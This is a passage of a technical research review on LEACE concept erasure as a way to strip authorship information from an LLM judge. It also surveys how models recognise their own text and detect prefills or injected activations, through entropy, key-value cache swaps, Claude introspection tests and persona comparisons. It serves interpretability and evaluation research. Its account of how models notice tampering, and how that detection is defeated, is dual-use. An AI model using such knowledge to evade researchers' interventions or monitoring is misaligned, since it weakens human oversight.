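Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, and let $z$ be 1 if the model wrote the text and 0 if someone else did. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define linear guardedness in terms of a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Activations linearly guard the label if no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A convex loss is one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, as squared error and the usual log loss do. They prove that this holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation:

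$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=1] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z=0] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Sigma_{xz} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, z) = \mathbf{0}.$$

The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{xz}$ measures how strongly each entry of the activation varies with the label. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $p$ is the share of texts written by the model, then $\Sigma_{xz} = p(1-p)\boldsymbol\delta$, so the cross-covariance is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

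To prove the first direction, suppose both classes have the same mean. A linear classifier gives each text the score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$, so the average score is also the same for both classes. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at the class's average score. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every text this average score.

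When the means differ, a linear classifier can beat the best constant guess, which under log loss gives every text the probability $p$. At that guess, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights $\mathbf{w}$ is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, z)$. This isn't zero when the means differ, so a small step against the gradient gives a linear classifier with lower loss.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for 90% of the model's own texts and −9 for the rest, while for human texts it is −1 for 90% and +9 for the rest. Both means are zero, so no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess under log loss, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the texts correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that a linear score can likewise raise the AUC above 0.5 even when the class means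 are equal. Distributions this lopsided may be rare, but linear guardedness constrains only the class means, so it doesn't rule them out.

### Deriving the edit

LEACE uses an affine edit, $r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, which multiplies every activation by the same matrix and adds the same vector. The cross-covariance after this edit is $\mathbf{A}\Sigma_{xz}$, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when $\mathbf{A}\Sigma_{xz} = \mathbf{0}$. For two classes, this means that $\mathbf{A}$ maps the mean difference to zero.

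Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else too. LEACE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{x}\rVert^2$. The solution is

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the factors do the following:

- $\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu$ subtracts the mean activation over all texts.
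- $\mathbf{W}$ is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It stretches and squeezes the space until the activations vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
- $\mathbf{P}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $\mathbf{W}\Sigma_{xz}$. With two classes, this space is the line along the whitened mean difference, so $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of the activation that lies along that line.
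- $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but also copes with directions in which the activations don't vary at all.

Subtracting the result from $\mathbf{x}$ removes the part that was correlated with the label.

Whitening makes this the smallest possible edit. Each entry of the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened components, which are uncorrelated with one another. To achieve guardedness, the edit must set the weight on the label-related component to zero. The other components are already uncorrelated with the label, so changing their weights would only add to the squared error. This argument applies to each entry separately, so the edit is still the smallest if some entries count more than others.

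Because LEACE subtracts $\boldsymbol\mu$, it leaves the overall mean unchanged. It therefore avoids the uniform shift that can lower the claim rate when researchers project out a direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with mean zero and total covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Half the texts are the model's own, and the mean difference is $\boldsymbol\delta = (2, 1)$. The model's own texts therefore have mean (1, 0.5), and the others have mean (−1, −0.5).

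Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second alone, which turns the mean difference into (1, 1). Projecting onto this line and undoing the whitening gives

$$\mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

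This matrix maps (2, 1) to itself, so subtracting its output removes the whole gap between the classes. For example, the matrix maps a text at (4, 0) to (2, 1), and subtracting that moves the text to (2, −1).

With two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}{\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol\delta}\,\boldsymbol\delta, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta.$$

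Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction of the best linear probe, which in the example is (0.5, 1), or (1, 2) after rescaling. LEACE measures how "own" an activation looks along the probe's direction and moves the activation along the mean difference. Ordinary projection uses a single direction for both steps, and the example shows the drawbacks of each choice.

| Edit | Gap between the class means that remains | Mean squared change |
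|---|---|---|
| LEACE | none | 2.5 |
| Orthogonal projection along the mean difference (2, 1) | none | 3.4 |
| Projecting out the probe's direction (1, 2) | 60% | 1.6 |

Projecting along the mean difference also achieves linear guardedness, but it removes much of the variation in the first coordinate, most of which has nothing to do with authorship. LEACE gives this coordinate less weight because a high value there is weaker evidence of authorship. Projecting out the probe's direction does not achieve linear guardedness. It subtracts (0.8, 1.6) from the mean difference, leaving (1.2, −0.6), which is 60% as long as the original. A new probe would detect the remaining difference.

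Belrose and colleagues give an even simpler example with two coordinates. The first, which could represent topic, is unrelated to the label. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label, so it could represent topic plus authorship. Orthogonal projection deletes the second coordinate, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, the best estimate of it that doesn't use authorship, reducing the change to 1.

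### Smaller edits that need more information

If researchers know who wrote each text at the time of the edit, they can make a smaller change. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, from the research group that helped develop the method, derives this version:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}(z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

For two balanced classes, it moves each of the model's own texts by $-\boldsymbol\delta/2$ and each of the others by $+\boldsymbol\delta/2$, so that both class means move to their midpoint. In the worked example the mean squared change is 1.25, half that of LEACE.

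The oracle version needs author labels, so it can't be applied to a judge in ordinary use, where nobody tells the judge who wrote what. It could be used in an experiment where the researchers know the authors, but an edit that depends on the label also writes information about the label into the activations. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group considers the method safer on a model with frozen parameters, because such a model can't learn to use the added information. Ordinary LEACE computes its output from the activation alone, so it can't add information about the author.

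EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* covers the case between the two, where the edit can be any function of the activation but can't use the label. The smallest such edit moves an activation along $\boldsymbol\delta$ by an amount that depends on the probability that the model wrote the text, given the activation. If that probability were always 0 or 1, the edit would be the same as the oracle's. EleutherAI acknowledges that the probability is hard to estimate well in thousands of dimensions. For authorship, estimating it would mean building an accurate non-linear detector before erasing anything.

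### Earlier and later erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older method that trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats on what remains. It needs many rounds because projecting out a probe's direction usually leaves part of the gap, as the last row of the table shows. Belrose and colleagues compared how INLP and LEACE erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model from Google. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of part-of-speech categories.

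The extra damage can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, LEACE harmed the model's predictions most at layer 11, while INLP harmed them most at layer 6. Probes predicted parts of speech most accurately in earlier layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be the wrong place to erase authorship.

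RLACE searches for an orthogonal projection by training an eraser and a classifier against each other with gradient descent. It came close to completely erasing gender information in BERT, but LEACE was about 100 times faster. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) needs no search. Its full form projects out the whole column space of $\Sigma_{xz}$, which with two classes is the method in the second row of the table. This achieves linear guardedness but changes the activations more than necessary.

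SPLINCE, a later method, also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the activations and a second label. With quality as the second label, it could help remove authorship information from a judge while keeping its assessment of quality. The benefit is smaller if researchers retrain the classifier that predicts quality, because SPLINCE and LEACE discard the same direction when there are two classes. For retrained linear classifiers, He and colleagues found AUC differences of at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE might still help inside a language model, because the later layers stay fixed after an edit.

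Projecting out a steering vector also belongs to this family. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that it is identical to LEACE when the activations are standardised, meaning that they have mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations. The whitening matrix is then the identity and drops out of the formula. Real activations aren't standardised, but for two classes this changes only the edit's side effects, since projecting out the exact mean difference always makes the class means equal. Gaintseva and colleagues also point out that an affine edit can sometimes be merged into the model's weights, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

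By this theory, Ackerman and Panickssery would have erased all linear information about authorship at the answer position by projecting out the mean difference over all texts. They instead projected out a vector computed only from trials with correct answers, minus a component for letters and pronouns. Some difference between the model's own texts and human ones therefore probably remained, even at the layer they edited.

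### What linear guardedness leaves behind

A curved boundary can separate two classes that have the same mean. For instance, if a chat model's own texts were more uniform than human ones, their activations might form a tight cluster in the middle of a wider cloud of activations from human texts. LEACE would not remove this pattern, and a classifier that drew a circle around the cluster would distinguish the two kinds of text well. The later layers of a language model could in principle do the same.

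He and colleagues measured how much information can survive in this form. They applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, erasing one attribute at a time, such as blond hair or a necktie. They then trained new classifiers and tested them on people whose photographs they hadn't used for training. Across 85 pairs of attributes, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Activations of text may behave differently, but these results are strong evidence that linear erasure is incomplete. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

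Authorship information can also survive within subgroups of texts, where even a linear classifier can detect it. Suppose that on one coordinate, the model's own news summaries average +1 and human ones −1, while its own forum posts average −1 and human ones +1. With equal numbers of each, both authors have an overall mean of zero, so LEACE would leave this coordinate unchanged. Anyone who knew the type of text could still use the coordinate to identify the author, and language models plainly represent whether a text is news or a forum post. Laubrock's German news texts and chat messages showed something of this pattern.

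He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable under certain conditions. Suppose the model's own texts are summaries more often than the human texts are, so that authorship and text type are associated. If an edit erases authorship across all texts, and the average activations of the two text types still differ, then some linear information about authorship must remain within at least one type. This is because the text type is a clue to the author, and the average activations for the two authors can coincide overall only if a difference between the authors within at least one type offsets that clue.

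Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The aim was to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping information about whether the patient had a collapsed lung. The two are correlated because doctors use tubes to treat collapsed lungs. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem guarantees. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier that was also given the diagnosis could still detect the tube, with an AUC of 0.77 on new patients, compared with 0.87 before the edit. Erasure also lowered a linear classifier's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73.

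The researchers propose task-conditional LEACE as an alternative, which removes the mean difference within each diagnosis but keeps the association between tube and diagnosis. This kept the AUC for collapsed lung at 0.87. On new patients, leakage within each diagnosis stayed at 0.77, mainly because non-linear classifiers still worked. The difference between the two edits was clearer when the researchers fitted both on the same X-rays they later attacked. A linear classifier scored 0.56 and 0.53 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.50 and 0.48 after the conditional version.

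An earlier result on BERT may show the same problem. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession. The difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations. The measure compares women and men within each profession, and equal means across all biographies don't guarantee equality within each one.

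The guarantee also covers only the layer and positions that researchers edited, so later layers can bring authorship information back from elsewhere.

### Concept scrubbing

To deal with later layers, Belrose and colleagues introduce concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model and switching them on together may not work, because each edit changes the activations that the following layers produce. They therefore fit the edits in order:

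1. Run the labelled texts up to the first layer and fit LEACE on the activations there.
2. Apply the edit, and pass the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the activations that come out, and repeat to the top of the model.

With this order, each edit also removes any linear information that the previous layer has rebuilt from non-linear traces. The last layer can rebuild such information too, and no edit removes it unless researchers add one to that layer's output.

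The LEACE paper reports tests of scrubbing on seven LLaMA and Pythia language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. The tests erased part-of-speech information, using about four million tokens to fit the edits and another four million to measure the effect. The table shows the prediction error of five of the models after scrubbing, in bits per byte, where higher is worse. The last column shows the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

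| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech, and that a study using only SAL would have overestimated this reliance. The comparison with SAL is convincing, but the LEACE column may not measure reliance on parts of speech alone.

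In the two largest Pythia models, scrubbing left predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still be able to predict from token frequencies, so part of the damage probably comes from activations unlike any that occurred in training. Erasing random directions is too mild a control to rule this out.

Scrubbing also used up to 500 GB of disk space or memory to store every token's activations between layers. Researchers can recompute the activations instead, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

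LEACE can also make activations longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example, it moves a text at (0, 1) to (−1, 0.5), about 12% further from the origin. This growth can build up over many layers, and in early experiments it caused numerical failures in some models. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. Any such mixture still achieves linear guardedness, since both matrices send the mean difference to zero.

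"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" calls for tests that scrub concepts much narrower than parts of speech and measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Authorship would be a good candidate. With two classes, scrubbing would remove one direction per layer instead of 17, so it should do less damage to the model.

### A design for authorship

The choice of labels determines what the edit removes. Labelling texts as the model's own or human would produce the largest gap between the classes, but much of it would reflect AI writing in general. Using another chat model's texts instead of human ones would isolate what is specific to the model, though the gap would be smaller and harder to estimate. LEACE accepts more than two classes, so researchers could also give the model, human writers and each comparison model a class of their own. The edit would then make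 all the class means equal, and with six classes it would remove at most five directions per layer.

A third possibility is to label texts by whether the model claimed or denied writing them. At the answer position, this label would largely coincide with "Yes" and "No", so erasing it could impair answers to unrelated questions. This version is best used as a comparison, to show the effect of removing the model's verdict while leaving the evidence in the text untouched. For the main edit, the labels should record true authorship, and the data should include texts that the model misjudged, so that authorship and verdict don't always coincide.

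The number of texts may be the biggest obstacle. LEACE's guarantee holds for the activations used to fit it, and errors in the estimated mean difference leave a gap in new ones. He and colleagues estimate the squared size of this leftover gap, in whitened coordinates, as roughly

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of samples. They also convert it into the AUC of a linear classifier that knew exactly where the leftover gap was. The table applies their formula to Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, with half the texts by the model.

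| Texts used to fit the edit | AUC that the leftover gap would allow |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 |
| 500,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 |

These are rough upper limits. A real classifier has to estimate the direction of the leftover gap from its own data, and the gap can't be larger than it was before the edit. But the experiment on photographs suggests the scale is about right. It used about 93,000 images to fit each edit in 768 dimensions, and linear classifiers still reached 0.54 to 0.55 on new images. Matching that ratio of samples to dimensions for Llama would require about 500,000 texts.

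A few hundred pairs were enough to find a useful steering vector but would be far too few to fit LEACE. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate the texts used for fitting perfectly, whatever their labels. LEACE would reduce a probe on those texts to chance accuracy but might have little effect on new ones. There is more data for fitting edits at the text's own tokens, because every token counts as a sample, but neighbouring tokens are similar and add less information than separate texts would.

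LEACE can also remove information about topic and length if they correlate with the authorship label. If the model's own texts are about different subjects from the human ones, the mean difference includes a difference in subject, and LEACE will remove some of the model's information about the subject. Having every author write about the same articles prevents this. Each author should also have the same share of the texts in every text type. Researchers could then use the conditional version of LEACE, which removes the mean difference within each type, such as news summaries or continuations. In a balanced collection, this also makes the overall means equal, so the conflict that He and colleagues describe disappears. However, the conditional version needs a large sample of each text type. In the X-ray experiment, it worked worst in a group that had only about 100 images with a tube.

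Length is harder to handle because it may be part of how the model recognises its own text. If researchers trim all texts to the same length before fitting LEACE, the edit targets style and content, and the model can still use length on untrimmed texts. If they don't trim, the edit also removes some information about length, and a fall in recognition could come from losing that information or from losing style and content. Comparing the two versions would show how much length contributes.

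Even with matched texts, erasing authorship may harm other information that overlaps with it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE to measure such overlap. They score a probe by how much better it predicts a concept than a constant guess does, then erase a different concept and compute the share of the score that is lost. Researchers could do the same for topic, quality and politeness after erasing authorship. Pont and Garth also describe a way to separate overlapping concepts before erasure. On average, it raised accuracy in the worst-affected group by about 22 points and left a similar amount of the erased concept detectable.

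The edit should cover the text's own tokens, the question and the markers after the text, since any of these may hold evidence of authorship. Each kind of position needs its own fit, because an edit fitted on summary tokens is not guaranteed to erase authorship information from question tokens. Even with separate fits, attention can pick out particular tokens, such as the opening words, where the model's own texts and others still differ on average. This is the same subgroup problem as before, except that the subgroups are positions in the text instead of text types.

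Erasing true authorship at the answer position is easier but less informative. The model's preference for "Yes" over "No" is close to a linear function of its last activation, so if the edit makes the mean activation there the same for all authors, the average preference must also be nearly the same, regardless of what the model has computed about the text. The model would appear to have lost its ability to recognise its own writing, but only because the edit had blocked the answer. A drop in recognition after editing only the text's tokens would be much better evidence that the model had been using the information erased there.

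## Surprise and stored intentions as other routes to recognition

Erasing authorship information from a model's activations on a text ends self-recognition only if the model has no other way to tell that the text is its own. It could also use its predictions, either by detecting that its own text is less surprising than other text or by comparing a reply with what it had been about to say. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct appears to do both. But researchers have mostly found the two in different tasks, so it is unclear whether the model could fall back on one if an edit removed the other.

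### Entropy on a model's own text

The surprise of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given it. The entropy of a prediction is the surprise to expect on average:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats if it gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5.

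If a program draws tokens exactly in proportion to the model's probabilities, surprise equals entropy on average, because unlikely tokens turn up as rarely as the model predicts. Another author's text usually contains more low-probability tokens, so its average surprise is higher than the entropy. A model that tracked this difference would have evidence of authorship that doesn't depend on information about its own style.

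G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions while it read answers to 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama and four other chat models had written the answers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or as plain text, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base model's entropy was nearly the same on Llama's answers as on the other models' answers. When all five chat models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own, which rules out the explanation that Llama's answers were simply easier to predict.

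The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The difference is much larger between Llama's own chat replies, which have a median entropy of 0.02 nats, and web text, which has a median of 1.74. But that comparison also changes the format and the kind of text, so the smaller figures are a better measure of the effect of authorship.

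OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has published checkpoints from each stage of training, which let G. and Lindsey see when the gap appears. After pretraining, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Last stage completed | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
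|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| DPO | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The first two post-training stages don't require training the model on text it has just produced, so such training isn't necessary for the effect. G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may reinforce itself. Post-training makes the model more confident about assistant replies, so it encounters fewer surprising tokens there, which makes its next predictions even more confident.

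They call the entropy gap implicit recognition. That term may be too strong, because a model that had only become confident about the kind of text it writes would show the same gap without representing who wrote the text. In that case, erasing authorship information could leave the gap in place.

### How surprise affects the next prediction

To find out whether surprise causes the change in entropy, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy $H$. They appended one token, chosen from anywhere between the most likely and the quite unlikely, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. With $S$ as the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

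$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The slope $a$ was positive, so a token more surprising than expected left the model less certain about what came next. The slope was similar for the chat model in conversation and for both the chat and base models on web text. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative when the chat model was starting a reply.

Suppose that $H$ is 2 nats, $S$ is 3 nats and $a$ is 0.4 (an invented value). With $\beta = 0$, entropy rises by 20%, to 2.4 nats. With $\beta = -0.3$, it falls by 10%, to 1.8 nats, even though the token was more surprising than expected. So something other than surprise makes the chat model more certain in its own turn.

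The researchers also grouped activations by how surprising the incoming token had been, averaged each group, and steered the model towards these averages in the first 40 of its 80 layers. Steering towards high surprise raised the output's entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. When they instead grouped activations by the entropy of the model's prediction, steering across a range of 0.93 nats moved the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 on web text. The model's record of surprise therefore affects how certain it is, while its record of its own entropy is readable but hardly affects its certainty.

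A record of surprise doesn't by itself lead a model to report that a text is foreign. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in the output of 19 open-weight models with an odd word, such as "scarf", while the models were writing. Surprise over the next eight tokens rose in all 19, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been replaced. The model with the largest rise remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies, while another with a rise of 0.18 nats did so in 46%.

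Nobody asked these models whether their output had changed, so their failure to mention a change doesn't show that they couldn't detect one. Between 62% and 97% of the replies also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which could have raised surprise further. Cetoli's results are better evidence that the signal is widespread than that models can't report it.

### Comparing a reply with what came before it

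Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can report a prefill such as "Haggis is" when asked, and it might do so by detecting that the words were surprising given its own predictions. G. and Lindsey had some reason to expect this, because a prefill on an unplanned topic also raised the entropy of the rest of the reply. The chat model tends to settle on a topic in advance. Its 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food", covered a narrower range of topics than the base model's.

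Their test used the model's stored keys and values. For every token it has read, each attention head computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The program stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Replacing those of the user's message changes what the model finds when it looks back at the message, while leaving the reply as it was. The experiment had five steps:

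1. A system prompt tells the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply. It asks the model to answer the user's question, examine its answer and give a verdict.
2. The user asks the model to think of a food. The researchers either let it choose freely or prefill "Haggis is".
3. The model completes its answer.
4. Just before the model examines the answer, the researchers replace the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from "Describe haggis", a request of the same length.
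5. The model gives its verdict, and the researchers read the probability of "PREFILLED".

For prefilled answers, the swap made the stored request match the reply. The probability of "PREFILLED", which had been at least 0.56, fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics tested and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. For freely chosen answers, the swap created a mismatch, and the model wrongly reported a prefill for all eight topics. This second result is a little weaker because the swap was tried at several moments, and a topic counted as a success if any of them worked. When the swap took effect from the first token of the reply, it worked for only five of the eight topics.

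Since a late swap is enough to reverse the verdict, the model must look back at the user's message when it judges the reply, and can't be relying only on a signal from when it processed the prefill. Its explanations probably don't describe how it reached the verdict. They mention phrasing, and the system prompt had told it to look for changes of style, but the swap reversed the verdict without changing a word of the reply.

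The comparison could still depend on the record of surprise. To check, G. and Lindsey computed each layer's attention output with the original keys and values and again with the swapped ones, then added back only part of the difference. Adding the part inside the subspace that represents entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while adding the part outside it reproduced the swap's full effect.

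That subspace comes from 16 sets of averages, so it covers only a small share of the model's 8,192 dimensions. It therefore isn't very surprising that adding this part alone did nothing. The result for the remainder is more informative, because leaving out the linear record of surprise should have weakened the effect if the verdict had depended on it.

It is less certain that the model compares the reply with an intention. The swapped keys and values come from a request about haggis, so they contain the request as well as any plan the model had formed. The model may have checked only whether the reply answered that request. This can't explain why it flagged "Haggis is" before the swap, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", but it could explain why the swap worked so well. A cleaner test would swap between two open requests that had led the model to choose different foods.

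### The same question in Claude

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* come closer to that test because they leave the request unchanged. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the researcher filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident.

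The researcher then added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding a vector for another word didn't have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" vector after the forced word. If Claude were only rereading the sentence to work out what it would have said, it should have found "bread" as unlikely as before, so the result suggests that Claude consults activations stored before the answer.

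The vector worked best slightly over halfway through the network. In two other tests of whether Claude could report on its internal states, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through, and steering there did not change Claude's answer to the question about the forced word. This suggests that Claude has several narrow mechanisms for reporting on itself. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, though many older Claude models showed smaller ones.

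*Latent Introspection* (2026) also supports the idea that models can consult stored activations. The study added a concept to a model's stored keys and values, then stopped steering before asking about it. After reading a document that explained how such detection might work, the model reported the concept in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%. Without the document, the injection made almost no difference to its answers, so the prompt can strongly affect whether a model uses this information.

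*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more general objection to calling any of this introspection. The researchers tested whether four open-weight models could tell a change to their activations from an unusual prompt. Even when instructed to distinguish the two, the models often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may be detecting that something is odd without knowing that anyone has altered their activations.

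Their experiments didn't involve prefills, and general oddness is a poor explanation of the "bread" result. Adding a vector should make the model's state odder, yet adding the vector for that word made Claude accept it more often. Acceptance seems to depend on whether the word fits the stored activations. This doesn't require any awareness of having had an intention, but the distinction doesn't matter for erasure, because either way the evidence is on tokens before the reply, and an edit to the reply's own tokens wouldn't change it.

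### The Assistant persona as a reference

In these tests, the model judges something in its own turn. To study texts out of context, G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both write and judge summaries as 22 personas, from a librarian to Shakespeare. Each persona wrote 30 one-sentence news summaries, then said how likely it was to have written the summaries of every persona. The ordinary Assistant, without a persona, also judged them all.

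For the Assistant's judgements, G. compared two ways of reading the same text. Let $H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)$ be the average entropy when the Assistant reads persona $p$'s summaries, and $H_p(\text{text}_p)$ the average when the persona reads its own. The entropy gap is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p).$$

The more uncertain the Assistant was on a persona's summaries, compared with the persona itself, the less likely it was to claim them. For example, if the Assistant's uncertainty on the pirate's summaries were 2.0 nats and the pirate's were 1.2, the gap would be 0.8. Across the 22 personas, this gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the probability that the Assistant claimed the summaries.

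This correlation is strong partly because it compares averages over 30 summaries, which smooths out differences between individual texts. It also doesn't show that entropy causes the claims. Distinctive personas differ from the Assistant in many ways, and the distance between a persona's average activation and the Assistant's predicts the claims slightly better, with a correlation of −0.88. The Assistant may recognise pirate talk directly rather than by how hard it is to predict.

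When other personas do the judging, their claims aren't always symmetric. The pirate gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. For distinctive personas like these, comparing the judge's entropy with the author's doesn't predict the answers. A comparison with the Assistant works better:

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g),$$

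where $e$ is the judge and $g$ the author. The judge tends to claim a text if it is more certain of the text than the Assistant would be. G. tried 23 personas, including the Assistant, as the point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the best three.

G. suggests that the model may be carrying out something like a likelihood-ratio test, in which it asks how much more probable the text $x$ is under the current persona than under the Assistant:

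$$\log q_e(x) - \log q_{\text{Asst}}(x).$$

Here $q_e$ and $q_{\text{Asst}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to the text in each role. Post-training shapes the Assistant more than any other character, so the Assistant is a natural default alternative. G. presents this as a hypothesis and has not traced the computation inside the model.

The comparison also doesn't explain how the Assistant recognises its own writing, though it helps explain how a pirate judges a dragon. When the Assistant is the judge, both terms are the same, so the difference is always zero. G. looked for another reference that the Assistant might use, including the base model, and found none.

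Low entropy can't be enough for that either. The Assistant has very low entropy on famous passages it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never claims to have written them. It must use some other cue to recognise that the text belongs to another author. *LLM Self-Recognition* also shows the limits of predictability as a cue. Without the source article, Ministral-3-8B usually found human summaries easier to predict than its own, so perplexity had an AUC of 0.32. A classifier could still read authorship from the model's activations.

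### Steering the entropy direction

G. also steered Llama along its main entropy direction at different token positions, using 20 summaries by Llama and 20 by humans. The table gives the average probability that Llama answered "Me", claiming the summary as its own, under the strongest steering, applied across layers 0 to 28.

| Tokens steered | Towards low entropy | Towards high entropy |
|---|---|---|
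| None | 0.85 on own, 0.16 on human | 0.85 on own, 0.16 on human |
| All tokens | About 0.99 on both | About 0.05 on both |
| Only those before the summary | 0.71 on human, own roughly unchanged | Lower |
| Only the summary | About 0.06 on own, low on human | About 0.06 on own, low on human |

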